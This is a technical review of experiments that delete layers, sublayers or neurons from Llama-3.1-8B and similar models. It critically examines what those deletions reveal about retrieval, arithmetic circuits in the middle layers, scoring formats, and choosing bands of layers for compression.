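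The drops were larger still on key-value retrieval, which requires the model to find the value that belongs to a given key. Deleting one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.8, while deleting any later layer left it nearly perfect. The original LLaMA 7B also lost accuracy when some middle layers were deleted, notably layers 8 and 10, where the team traced part of the loss to a few attention heads.

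Song and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers. Deleting an early layer damages nearly everything the model does, so a fall in retrieval accuracy doesn't show that the layer specialises in retrieval. And if several middle layers can each retrieve the value, deleting any one of them would leave accuracy intact even though the model normally uses them all.

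On MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, deleting an early layer lowered the score by only 0.06 to 0.08, but deleting middle layers also lowered it. Tests differ in their starting scores and in the score expected from guessing, and a model that starts close to guessing can't drop much further, so the smaller drop doesn't mean the early layers are less important for maths.

The team also compared closed-book questions, which the model answers from memory, with open-book versions that supply the relevant facts in the prompt. Supplying the facts raised accuracy and reduced the loss from deletion at almost every layer, especially in the middle and deep layers. Perhaps those layers help to recall facts, and the prompt makes recall unnecessary. But the facts also make the questions easier. If the right answer leads by a wider margin, deleting a layer will flip fewer answers, whatever that layer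 does.

### Why multiple choice hides the damage

Song and colleagues scored the same model on MMLU in three ways. Two used likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. With both, only deletions of the earliest layers lowered the score much. In the third, the model had to write its answer, and deleting middle and deeper layers also lowered the score substantially.

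Likelihood scoring picks the option $y$ with the highest probability given the question $q$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \log p(y \mid q)$$

Suppose the intact model gives B a probability of 60% and the other three letters 10% each. After a deletion, B has 3%, the others have 1% each, and the remaining 94% is on line breaks and words like "The". B is still more likely than A, C or D, so the score doesn't change. But if the model writes freely, it will probably start with something other than these letters.

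In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-8B after setting half of its weights to zero. Deleting layers raises the same scoring problem. Of the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model got 12% of the English ones and 39% of the Swahili ones right only as multiple choice. In such cases the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth. The pruned model's single most probable answer was right 37.8% of the time, down from 46.9%. When it had ten attempts at each question, at least one was right 56.3% of the time, against 57.0% before pruning, so it could still produce most of the answers it had lost.

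Generation scoring can also exaggerate damage. To a question about when the Azores were discovered, the intact Qwen model generated "Around 1427" and the pruned one generated "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the second answer as a failure, although 1427 is in the 15th century.

Deleting a layer can also do more damage in longer answers, because each token the model generates becomes input for the next. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) finds that after layer deletion, early deviations persist and spread to later tokens, while multiple-choice tests depend only on the first step. If a deletion left each top prediction unchanged 95% of the time, the upper end of Lad and colleagues' range, and the changes were independent, a 100-token answer would stay the same word for word only 0.6% of the time. Many changes would be harmless, but a wrong digit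 in a maths solution usually isn't. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) reports that removing attention heads from four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, hurt generation more than multiple choice, and gives the same explanation.

Song and colleagues attribute the extra drops on MMLU to multi-step reasoning and consistency over long texts. A simpler explanation for some of the drop could be that a damaged model still ranks the right option highest but fails to write it in a form the grader accepts.

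### Does reasoning depend on the deep layers?

Song and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning accuracy "relies heavily on deeper layers". This describes Qwen3-8B fairly well. On GSM8K, deleting layer 6, 23 or 35 of its 36 layers caused some of the largest drops in accuracy, which reached more than 50 percentage points.

Their own results for Llama-3.1-8B differ. When the model wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, the team found it most sensitive to deleting shallow and middle layers, while deeper layers played a stabilising role. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern, and the largest drops across the two models reached 60 points or more. The team also replaced the distilled model's attention output matrix with the base model's, one layer at a time. Scores fell by up to 6 points for early and middle layers and were comparatively stable for later ones.

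*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha et al., 2026) supports this reading for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Deleting some deeper layers had minimal effect on the tasks tested, but deleting layers near the middle led to frequent arithmetic mistakes. Summaries of news articles mostly remained good whichever layer was deleted, so having to write long text isn't enough to make a model fragile to losing a layer.

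The abstract's claim is true in the weak sense that GSM8K depends on deeper layers than HellaSwag, which hardly depends on any layers past the early ones. But for Llama-3.1-8B, "deeper" should mean the middle layers, not the last ones. We can learn little about reasoning in particular from the sensitivity to shallow layers, since deleting those layers ruins simpler tasks too.

Song and colleagues also looked for individual "reasoning heads" in the distilled model. Removing a single head lowered the GSM8K score by at most about 3 points in layer 12, 1.5 in layer 18 and 0.8 in layer 30. A score on GSM8K's full test set of 1,319 questions has a standard error of more than a point, so the heads in layer 30 may not matter at all.

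### Why the earliest layers matter so much

Every later layer depends on what the early layers write to the residual stream. If the model hasn't joined the pieces of a word by layer 3, the layers that work on the word's meaning receive fragments. Lad and colleagues regard layer 0 as an extension of the embedding that translates each token into the directions the other layers use. They say its output depends only on the current token, but that can't be strictly true of Llama, whose layer 0 has attention and can therefore draw on earlier tokens. After layer 0 of Llama-3-8B, Abdelwahab and colleagues' last-token probes already detected information from earlier tokens.

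Early layers also produce massive activations, a few numbers in the stream that are far larger than the rest. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) traces them in Llama-3-8B to the MLP of layer 1 (layer 2 in the paper's numbering). When that MLP processes the marker at the start of a text, a handful of its 14,336 neurons activate very strongly. Their output is added to the stream at that token and stays there until near the end of the model. Attention heads in later layers then put much of their attention on the start marker. A common explanation is that attending to the marker is harmless when no other token has information the head can use.

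Oh and colleagues zeroed the weights that feed the five strongest of these neurons, a total of 40,960 numbers, or 0.0005% of the model. Average perplexity on three collections of text rose from 8 to 123, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 73.0% to 39.4%, about what guessing would give. When they instead kept those weights and zeroed the corresponding weights of all the other neurons in the layer, accuracy was 71.0%. Perplexity rose to 21, so the other neurons contribute, but for these tests the MLP's most important function seems to be producing a few huge numbers at the start marker.

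Other researchers call single parameters in early MLPs "super weights" if removing just one wrecks the model. The result for Llama-3-8B is less extreme, since it involves thousands of weights. Oh and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B in their main experiments, and all three collapsed in the same way, so it would be surprising if Llama-3.1-8B did not.

The huge numbers are nearly the same for every text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that zeroing them in Llama 2 drastically increased perplexity. By comparing this with setting them to their averages, the paper concludes that they act as fixed biases. Deleting the layer that produces them may therefore be disastrous mainly because it removes a constant. But *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) finds that zeroing them does little or no harm in some models, such as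 Falcon-2-11B, and identifies no clear sign of which models will be harmed.

Deletion experiments on Llama-3.1-8B show that the model depends heavily on its first few layers, but they don't show why. Song and colleagues found the largest drops on HellaSwag and retrieval when they deleted those layers. Shrestha and colleagues generally left layer 0 out of their plots because its results were so poor. A fairly simple test would be to delete layer 1 but add back its average output at the start marker. If most of the performance returned, the damage would come mainly from losing that constant output; otherwise, the better explanation would be the loss of the layer's work on the rest of the text.

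## Arithmetic and the layers in the middle of the network

Deleting either of the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B ruins nearly everything the model does. If the model loses layer 15 or layer 18 instead, it still writes fluent text but gets most maths problems wrong. A layer is critical for a task if deleting it alone causes a large drop on that task, so layers 15 and 18 are critical for maths. Deleting them is more informative than deleting the first two because it gives strong evidence that a specific ability depends on particular layers.

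### The same two layers in four versions

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) deleted each layer in turn from four versions of Llama-3.1-8B by setting its weights to zero. The versions were the base model; Instruct; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, trained on text from a larger reasoning model; and Llama-3.1-8B-SimpleRL-Zoo, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for answers that a program could verify as correct. The researchers also tested four matching versions of Qwen-2.5-7B.

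Each damaged model wrote out solutions to 1,000 problems from GSM8K and 500 harder ones from MATH500, and answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Deleting layer 15 or 18 sharply reduced maths accuracy in most of the Llama versions. In Qwen, deleting layer 23 reduced it most. Across the two families, deleting a critical layer cut maths accuracy by 60% to 80%, while the largest drops on TriviaQA were only 10% to 30%. The team doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the original score. The same layers stood out at all five difficulty levels and in all seven subjects of MATH500.

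The simplest explanation for the match between versions is that every kind of further training starts from the base model's weights, where the later layers already depend on what layers 15 and 18 write to the residual stream. If those two layers already do their part of a calculation well, training on worked solutions is unlikely to move that work to other layers. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the critical layers form in pre-training and that post-training only refines them. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that swapping activations changes the answer at the same places in the base and Instruct models.

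The deletions only show which layers each version needs, though. Layer 18 could work quite differently after post-training and still be the layer whose deletion does the most damage. The critical layer for maths also isn't in the same position in every model. Qwen's is elsewhere because it was pre-trained differently.

Deleting layers would also lower the GSM8K score much more than the TriviaQA score even if it damaged calculation and recall equally, because a maths solution has many steps that all have to be right. If a deletion lowers the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 80%, the chance of getting an eight-step solution right falls from 85% to 17%. A trivia answer needs only one successful recall, and the team accepted any response that contained the right answer.

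In one of the team's examples, the model is asked how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 15, the base model correctly wrote that a page takes 20/8 minutes, but calculated this as 4 minutes instead of 2.5. It then correctly multiplied 120 by 4 to get 480 minutes, but wrote that 480/60 is 96 hours. The model planned the solution correctly but got both divisions wrong.

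Nepal and colleagues also deleted attention and the MLP separately in the Instruct model. At layer 15, deleting either one lowered accuracy, and the two drops added up. At layer 18, deleting the MLP did about as much damage as deleting the whole layer, while deleting attention did very little.

### How the tokens regroup

To look for a reason why these layers matter, Nepal and colleagues measured how the model groups tokens. They joined 14 maths problems and their solutions into one long prompt and ran it through the model once. Then they sorted the tokens' vectors after layer 0 into 50 clusters of similar vectors, did the same after every later layer, and compared each later clustering $D$ with the clustering $C$ from layer 0. Their measure is normalised mutual information:

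$$\mathrm{NMI}(C,D) = \frac{I(C,D)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(C)+H(D)\big)}$$

The entropy $H$ is higher the more evenly the tokens spread over the clusters, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing a token's cluster in $C$ helps to predict its cluster in $D$. The score is 1 if the clusterings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if $C$ groups "3" with "7" and "+" with "−", while $D$ groups "3" with "+" and "7" with "−", knowing a token's cluster in $C$ doesn't help to predict its cluster in $D$, so the score is 0.

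On the maths prompt, the score started high and dropped most steeply between layers 13 and 18. It hardly dropped on a prompt of 20 trivia questions with answers. Nepal and colleagues conjecture that the critical layers relate different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators, to one another, which a model has to do to solve a problem.

They call this analysis exploratory. A single long prompt per task may not be representative, mixing unrelated problems may complicate the result, and reading a finished solution isn't the same as writing one. They also suggest that the trivia score may stay flat because trivia questions contain fewer kinds of token. In that case the difference would come from the prompts, not from recall versus reasoning.

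The overlap with the deletion results is also loose, since the team singles out only two of the six layers from 13 to 18 as critical. The clustering also covers every token in the prompt, whereas a model produces its next digit from the last token alone. The steep drop seems real, because it appeared with anywhere from 10 to 70 clusters, but it is weak evidence about why layers 15 and 18 matter.

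### Wrong products in fluent text

Shrestha and colleagues, from the same group at New York University Abu Dhabi, studied what kind of mistake deleting a layer causes. They removed single layers from Instruct and tested it on GSM8K, HumanEval+ (writing short programs) and XSUM (summarising news articles). Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and HumanEval+, but the summaries got worse only when a deletion damaged the model's text in general.

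A damaged model can fail GSM8K for reasons other than poor maths, such as repeating itself until it reaches its output limit. To check for this, the team counted repeated four-token sequences and measured how similar the model's responses were to one another. Removing an early or late layer often made the text more repetitive. But the text was still largely normal around the layers whose removal made Llama's maths and coding scores collapse.

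The more direct check used 200 short sums with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" Shrestha and colleagues looked only at the first token after "Answer:". They measured the log-probability of the correct digit and how often it ranked first, before and after deleting layers. Deleting layers near the middle lowered both substantially.

In this test the model doesn't have to interpret a word problem or keep a long text coherent, so trouble with either can't explain a wrong answer. It also can't build on an earlier mistake, and that compounding is what makes GSM8K so sensitive. The log-probability could fall just because the model has become more likely to begin with a word like "The", but that shouldn't affect the accuracy, because the team restricted the output to the digits 0 to 9. The drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the deletions damage arithmetic itself.

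The sums are harder than they look, however, because the model has to work out 7 + 5 and subtract 6 in one pass, without first writing down 12. Even the intact Instruct model gets only about 60% of them right.

Shrestha and colleagues also quote a pruned model's answer to a problem about eggs. Gary has 4 chickens, then 8 times as many, and each lays 6 eggs a day. The model correctly found that he has 32 chickens, but wrote that 32 × 6 is 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 to get a weekly total and wrote 2,448 instead of 2,548. The answer is fluent and its method is correct despite the two arithmetic mistakes. The team doesn't name the model or the missing layer, but Llama often made such mistakes without a layer near the middle.

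Arithmetic can't explain all the failures, because HumanEval+ scores also collapsed at some layers, and short programs need little arithmetic. The team traced many of Qwen's coding failures to unbalanced parentheses. They broke down syntax errors only for Qwen and Mistral, so it is still unknown why Llama's programs fail.

### How layer 18 adds

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 MLP neurons in layer 18 of the base model that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. They tested the model on plain sums of two numbers up to 100 and on questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?"

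The team first looked for the layer where the two inputs become a sum. They used a form of activation patching that copies only a few directions of the last token's vector from one prompt to another:

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

Here $h_o$ is the vector from the original prompt, $h_c$ is the vector from the other prompt, and the columns of $R$ are up to 16 directions, which the team trained to carry one part of the question. For example, the original prompt might be "two months after April" and the other prompt "six months after October". If the directions carry the starting month, swapping in that part of the other prompt's vector should change the model's answer from "June" to "December".

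Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping either input of a calendar or clock question worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the answer worked almost every time. So the inputs are separate when they reach this MLP, and the answer is present just after it. The training could in principle find directions that change the answer but that the model doesn't use in normal runs. However, the team trained each task separately and found the same sublayer for all of them.

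To find the neurons, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output lies along the answer directions for addition. They picked the 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons where that part was more than 0.4 times as long as the whole output. Setting those 28 to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the others to zero instead lowered it to 86%, and most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers.

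The neurons encode a number $n$ as positions on several circles, each with its own period $T$:

$$\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big), \qquad T \in \{2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100\}$$

The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, because numbers such as 4, 14 and 24 share a position on it. The circle with period 2 encodes whether a number is odd or even. Each neuron belongs to one circle, and the neurons of a circle together point to the sum's position on it. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 5 and those with period 20 both point to 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 or by 20.

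Multiplication inside the MLP helps with this. As the MLP formula in the first section shows, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate value and an up value. In the tasks with months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one input through the gate and the other through the up value. The angles of two numbers add when their sines and cosines multiply in the right combination:

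$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

For plain addition the split isn't so neat, and every one of the 28 neurons reads both numbers through both values.

Even for months, the model adds ordinary numbers first. August is month 8, so "six months after August" becomes 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer directions from this question into a plain sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. For questions the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied number was still right in 63% of cases, so much of the difficulty with months seems to lie in the conversion after layer 18. The team hasn't studied how that conversion works.

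This is much stronger evidence than a deletion score, because it identifies the sublayer's input and output and the neurons that produce the output. It also explains why Nepal and colleagues could delete layer 18's attention with little effect but not its MLP. The link to GSM8K is still an inference, because Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, while the mistakes in Joy's and Gary's problems were in division and multiplication. Zeroing only the 28 neurons and running GSM8K would show how much of the damage from deleting layer 18 comes from losing the adder.

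### Five copies or one?

In an informal write-up, *Algorithms in a real LLM*, the independent researcher Yudin (2026) followed these circles through the neighbouring layers of the base model. He trained new probes for the six periods at each layer from 15 to 22. Each set of probes gave twelve directions, a sine and a cosine per period, which he removed from the last token's vector at that layer only.

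The intact model answered 69% of weekday questions correctly. Removal at layers 15 to 17 barely changed this accuracy, but removal at layer 18, 19 or 20 lowered it by 45 to 49 percentage points, at layer 21 by 32, and at layer 22 by 21. Yudin concludes that at least five adjacent layers each hold their own copy of the counting circuit.

A single copy of the sum passing through all five layers would produce the same numbers. Whatever layer 18 adds to the residual stream stays there, so the sum is also present after layers 19 and 20, and removing it at any of those points keeps it from reaching the later layers that use it. If layers 19 and 20 were real backups that could each supply the sum on their own, removing it at layer 18 should have little effect. The smaller losses at layers 21 and 22 also fit a single copy, because by then the model may have partly converted the number into a day.

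A more basic problem is that the figure for layer 18 conflicts with another of Yudin's experiments. There he removed twelve directions of the same kind at the same layer, and weekday accuracy fell only from 69% to 67%. He doesn't explain why accuracy drops by 2 points in one version of the test and about 45 in the other. The probes may have come from different training prompts, but until someone finds the reason, neither number is safe to rely on.

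The weekday test also appears to have had only about 98 questions, which gives a standard error of four or five percentage points. As a control, Yudin removed the same directions while the model answered questions about capital cities, and accuracy didn't change, so the removal doesn't break the model in general. A weekday question that needs no counting would have been a closer control, since the removed directions may also help the model name a day. After Yudin removed all the directions from layers 15 to 22 at once, the model still answered 29% of weekday questions correctly (guessing gives 14%) and 44% of month questions (guessing gives 8%). The model therefore has some way to count that these probes don't capture.

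### Can losing a late layer help?

The blog post *When Less is More*, from January 2026, makes the surprising claim that some deletions improve the model's maths. It is also informal work. The blogger removed each of the 32 layers in turn from what appears to be the base model and ran 100 GSM8K questions each time, with five worked examples in the prompt. These are some of the results:

| Deleted layer | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Rise in perplexity |
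|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 19,103 |
| 13 | 10 | 1.58 |
| 15 | 11 | 1.89 |
| 18 | 10 | 2.76 |
| 24 | 53 | 1.61 |
| 28 | 59 | 2.00 |
| 31 | 2 | 44.73 |

Deleting layer 13, 15 or 18 harmed arithmetic more than deleting any other layer except those at the two ends of the model. This supports Nepal and colleagues' result with different code and a different prompt, and adds layer 13. Deleting layer 15 harmed general text prediction, as measured by perplexity, slightly less than deleting layer 28 did, but it harmed arithmetic far more. Someone who used perplexity to choose which layers to delete could therefore remove one that arithmetic depends on.

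The improvements are much less convincing. With 100 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7 points, and the blogger's 95% interval for the gain at layer 28 runs from −3 to +25. Layer 28 is also the best of 32 attempts, so its score is probably partly luck.

The blogger replies that the gains cluster in layers 22 to 29, and suggests that these layers interfere with precise calculation. But the eight scores in that range average 50%, only two points above the intact model, and vary around that average by about 5 points. Tests of 100 questions each would vary by about that much even if none of the eight deletions had any effect. Chance would produce somewhat less variation if every test used the same 100 questions, as seems likely. The post doesn't check the gain on a second set of questions. Nepal and colleagues used 1,000 questions, enough to make a real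 gain of 11 points unmistakable.

The table supports the claim that the model can do without most of these late layers on GSM8K when they are deleted one at a time. This fits Shrestha and colleagues' results for Instruct.

### What the adder needs from other layers

The MLP of layer 18 can add two numbers only if both have reached the last token. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, traced this step in the base version of Llama-3-8B, the earlier release, using sums with three-digit answers. (Yan numbers the layers from 1, so the numbers here are one lower.) Yan copied vectors from one sum to another and checked whether the model then gave the first sum's answer to the second. Up to the output of layer 15, copying the last token's vector never transferred the answer, while copying all the other tokens' vectors transferred it about 99% of the time. From the output of layer 16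 onwards, the results were reversed.

The model may not have finished the sum by layer 16. Copying a vector that holds the two numbers would transfer the answer just as well, because later layers could still add them. Yan then switched off attention in every layer from a chosen layer to the end. Accuracy fell to about zero when this started at layer 16 but stayed above 99.9% when it started at layer 17. Yan's prose puts this boundary one layer earlier than the results table does. By layer 17, the last token has therefore received all the necessary information from the other tokens, and the MLPs can complete the calculation.

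If Llama-3.1-8B works the same way, layers 15 and 18 may be critical for different reasons. Feucht and colleagues found that the number of months or days to add reaches the last token at layer 15. Deleting that layer could ruin a sum by keeping the number from getting there, even if layer 15 does no adding. Moving the number can't be the layer's only role, since deleting just its MLP also hurts performance.

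Other layers also contribute to the sum. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) used activation patching on every attention head and MLP of Llama-3-8B. Only a few heads had a large effect. The first MLP mattered at the numbers and the operator, and many MLPs in the middle and late layers mattered at the last token, where they raised the score of the right answer. In the blog's table for Llama-3.1-8B, every deletion from layer 2 to layer 18 lowered the GSM8K score by at least 14 points. Those layers also process the question, so not all of that loss comes from arithmetic, but the damage isn't limited to two layers.

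Llama-3.1-8B thus needs layers 15 and 18 for arithmetic, and the MLP of layer 18 very probably computes sums. This is a narrower claim than Nepal and colleagues' conclusion that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers. Even addition isn't confined to the 28 neurons. With all 28 set to zero, the model still got 24% of its sums right, whereas always giving the most common answer would score 1%. The rest of the addition must happen elsewhere in layer 18 or in other layers.

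## Deleting a band of adjacent layers

Deleting one layer at a time can hide what a model depends on, because other layers may make up for the missing one. Researchers therefore also delete bands of adjacent layers. Most do this to make a model smaller and faster, so they try only the few bands whose deletion looks least harmful, then train the shortened model to repair the damage.

### The grid of bands

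A band has a first layer $s$ and a length $n$. Deleting it passes the input of layer $s$ straight to layer $s+n$:

$$h_{s+n} = h_s$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 528 possible bands of adjacent layers: 32 of one layer, 31 of two, and so on down to one of all 32. The results fill a triangle on a grid with the band's first layer $s$ along one side and its length $n$ along the other. Each cell holds the damage $D(s,n)$ from deleting that band, for example the rise in prediction loss or the fall in accuracy.

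The interaction of a band is its damage minus the sum of the damages from deleting its layers one at a time:

$$I(s,n) = D(s,n) - \sum_{k=s}^{s+n-1} D(k,1)$$

A positive interaction means that deleting the layers together does more damage than you would expect from deleting each one separately. This would happen if the layers could make up for one another's loss. A negative interaction can mean that the layers carry out successive steps of one computation. If layer 15 brings a number to the last token and layer 18 adds it, deleting either layer ruins the sum, so deleting both does no further damage to it.

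Accuracy is a poor measure of the interaction between deleted layers because it can't fall below zero. In the GSM8K test from the blog post *When Less is More*, deleting layer 13, 15 or 18 alone removed nearly 40 of the intact model's 48 points, so any band that contains all three must have a negative interaction. The small and probably random gains from deleting layers 22 to 29 one at a time add up to a predicted score of 64% for a model without all eight, which is hardly believable. Prediction loss has far more room to rise, so it gives a more meaningful interaction.

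Interactions are also noisy. For a band of eight layers, the formula multiplies the intact model's score, and therefore its error, by seven. Even on GSM8K's full test set, the interaction would have a standard error of around 10 points if the errors of the separate runs were independent. A complete grid would require the model to write about 700,000 solutions.

Nobody seems to have published a full grid covering all 528 bands of adjacent layers in Llama-3.1-8B. The closest is a plot in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024), from a team at NVIDIA. It shows the base model's prediction loss after deleting 1, 2, 8 or 16 adjacent layers from different starting points, which covers at most 105 bands. Deletions at the beginning and end of the model raised the loss most. The team doesn't calculate interactions, but the numbers behind the plot would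 be enough to calculate them for those lengths.

### How far a band turns the stream

Instead of testing every band, most researchers look for layers that barely change the residual stream. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer by its block influence, which is 1 minus the average cosine between the layer's input and output:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+1}\|}\right]$$

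The average covers all the tokens in a sample of unlabelled text. A layer that leaves the stream's direction unchanged scores 0. The method deletes the layers with the lowest scores, which need not be adjacent.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, score a whole band by the angle between its input and its output:

$$d(h_s, h_{s+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_s \cdot h_{s+n}}{\|h_s\|\,\|h_{s+n}\|}\right)$$

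This angular distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. Gromov and colleagues measure it at the last token, the only one whose vector can depend on the entire text, and average it over many texts. For each $n$, they delete the band of $n$ layers with the smallest average distance.

Suppose that eight adjacent layers each have a cosine of 0.98 between input and output. Each one turns the stream by about 11.5 degrees and has a block influence of 0.02. If every layer turns the stream in a new direction, unrelated to the earlier turns, the cosines multiply:

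$$0.98^8 \approx 0.85$$

That corresponds to a total turn of about 32 degrees. But if every layer continues the same turn, the angles add up to about 92 degrees, and the band's output is roughly at right angles to its input. The block influence scores are the same in both cases, so a researcher can't use single-layer scores to determine how much a band changes the stream.

Angular distance measures the total turn correctly, but a small turn can still matter. A layer could add one short vector that a later layer needs, such as the result of a sum, and the cosine would barely change. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) still chooses the cosine over the obvious alternatives, because straight-line distance makes early layers look unimportant, the dot product makes deep layers look unimportant, and choosing layers by perplexity gives different answers for different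 sample texts.

Gromov and colleagues expect deleting a band to do less harm than deleting the same number of scattered layers, because it creates one place, rather than several, where a layer receives input it wasn't trained on. Sreenivas and colleagues compared the two by deleting 16 layers from Llama 3.1 8B. Deleting scattered layers, chosen because each had little effect on the loss individually, gave a lower prediction loss than deleting any band. But on Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, the model with scattered deletions scored 50%, the same as guessing, while the model with the best band deleted scored 59.5%. This comparison somewhat favours the band, because the team used Winogrande to choose it. Still, the gap remained during retraining, so prediction loss alone was a bad guide to which layers to delete.

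### Sudden drops and smooth losses

Gromov and colleagues ran their experiments shortly before Llama 3.1 came out, on Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Phi-2 and the first Qwen models. After deleting a band of layers, they trained each model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text to recover lost performance.

The Llama 2 models kept nearly their full MMLU score until 45% to 55% of the layers were deleted, and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. Mistral 7B dropped at about 35%, Phi-2 at 25% and the Qwen models at 20%. But the loss on web text, measured after recovery training, rose slowly and steadily as more layers were deleted, even at the point where MMLU scores collapsed.

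Likelihood scoring could explain part of this contrast, because damage lowers accuracy only when a wrong option becomes more likely than the right one. It can't explain all of it, because the loss also jumped in the models without recovery training. Gromov and colleagues leave open why recovery training smooths the loss but not the accuracy.

The thresholds probably don't apply to Llama-3.1-8B. Meta trained it on roughly seven times as much text as Llama 2, and Gromov and colleagues suspect that longer training makes a model's layers less redundant.

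Their more durable result is that a low score straight after a deletion is weak evidence that the deleted layers held the missing knowledge. They also tried a simpler method on Llama-2-70B, deleting the deepest layers but keeping the final one. MMLU accuracy fell rapidly towards guessing, but the recovery training brought it back to about the level of the model whose deleted band had been carefully chosen. A few hundred million tokens of general web text can hardly teach a model the contents of an exam, so the knowledge must have survived in the remaining layers. The training repaired the connection between the layers on either side of the gap.

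Reasoning seemed more sensitive to deletion. Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag began to fall as soon as Gromov and colleagues deleted any layers, while its score on a version of MMLU with written reasoning stayed flat for a while. They take this as initial evidence that the deeper layers matter for reasoning itself and not just for writing long answers. The comparison isn't very convincing. The model scored about 43% on MMLU with written reasoning and 69% without it before any layers were deleted, so the written reasoning wasn't helping even then. HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation, is also closer to plain text prediction than to multi-step reasoning.

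### Why the last layer should stay

In nearly all of these models, the bands that included the final layer turned the stream the most or almost the most, and Gromov and colleagues advise never deleting that layer. Men and colleagues traced its importance to one sublayer. They measured the perplexity of Llama-2-7B on 100 texts:

| Deleted from the last layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
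| Attention | 7.65 |
| MLP | 12.35 |
| Both | 13.37 |

Men and colleagues suggest that the last MLP works as part of the output matrix, preparing the vector for the final scores. The same is probably true of Llama-3.1-8B, since deleting layer 31 reduced its GSM8K score to nearly zero in the blog's test.

It is unclear whether NVIDIA kept the last layer when it cut Llama 3.1 8B in half. Sreenivas and colleagues chose to remove layers 16 to 31. Their plots count from 1, so these would be layers 15 to 30 in this report's numbering, which starts at 0, and the last layer would remain. But an NVIDIA tutorial calls layers 16 to 31 the last 16, which is only true when counting from 0. In that case, NVIDIA removed the last layer and kept layer 15. Comparing the final layer of the released model with layers 15 and 31 of the original could show which one was kept, unless later training changed the weights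 too much to match them.

### Eight layers fewer

Shrestha and colleagues removed eight of the 32 layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose the layers by block influence, from the end of the model, or greedily, by repeatedly deleting the layer whose removal did the least harm and then retesting. Each method removes a quarter of the layers, but only taking them from the end guarantees that they are adjacent, so the results from the other two may not apply to deleting a band.

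For recovery training, the intact model generated answers to about 90,000 prompts from a public collection called Dolci, and the shortened model was trained on those answers. The training used QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by freezing the model's weights in compressed form and training a small number of added ones. After this training, the model with layers chosen by block influence kept an average of 90.3% of its original score on seven multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on four tests that require it to write.

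Guessing accounts for part of that gap. A model that answered at random would keep about 52% of the original multiple-choice scores and almost nothing on the written tests. If we count only the part of each score above guessing, the shortened model kept about 76% on the multiple-choice tests, or 86% without OpenBookQA. Scores on the written tests still fell more, but the difference is smaller than the published averages suggest.

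The losses grew steadily with the number of layers removed. This table gives the percentage of the original score that remained when layers were deleted by block influence and the model then received recovery training. MBPP+, like HumanEval+, tests programming, and XSUM tests summarising.

| Layers removed | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 81 | 73 | 98 | 86 |
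| 3 | 93 | 76 | 56 | 96 | 80 |
| 6 | 82 | 66 | 53 | 79 | 70 |
| 8 | 76 | 63 | 39 | 75 | 63 |

In return, the model ran about 1.3 times as fast with eight layers missing.

With just two layers removed from the end, the model kept 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its XSUM score. If those two included layer 31, as the method's description implies, losing the last layer might explain the low XSUM score. But the training data also matters. A model with eight layers removed from the end, which Shrestha and colleagues took from another team's work, kept 64% of its XSUM score after training on a different set of answers.

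The greedy method partly accounts for interactions because it retests the model after every deletion. It did worse than block influence for Llama, keeping 54% on the written tests, but better for Qwen. The method searches for the deletion that does the least harm before recovery training, which may not be the one that training can repair best.

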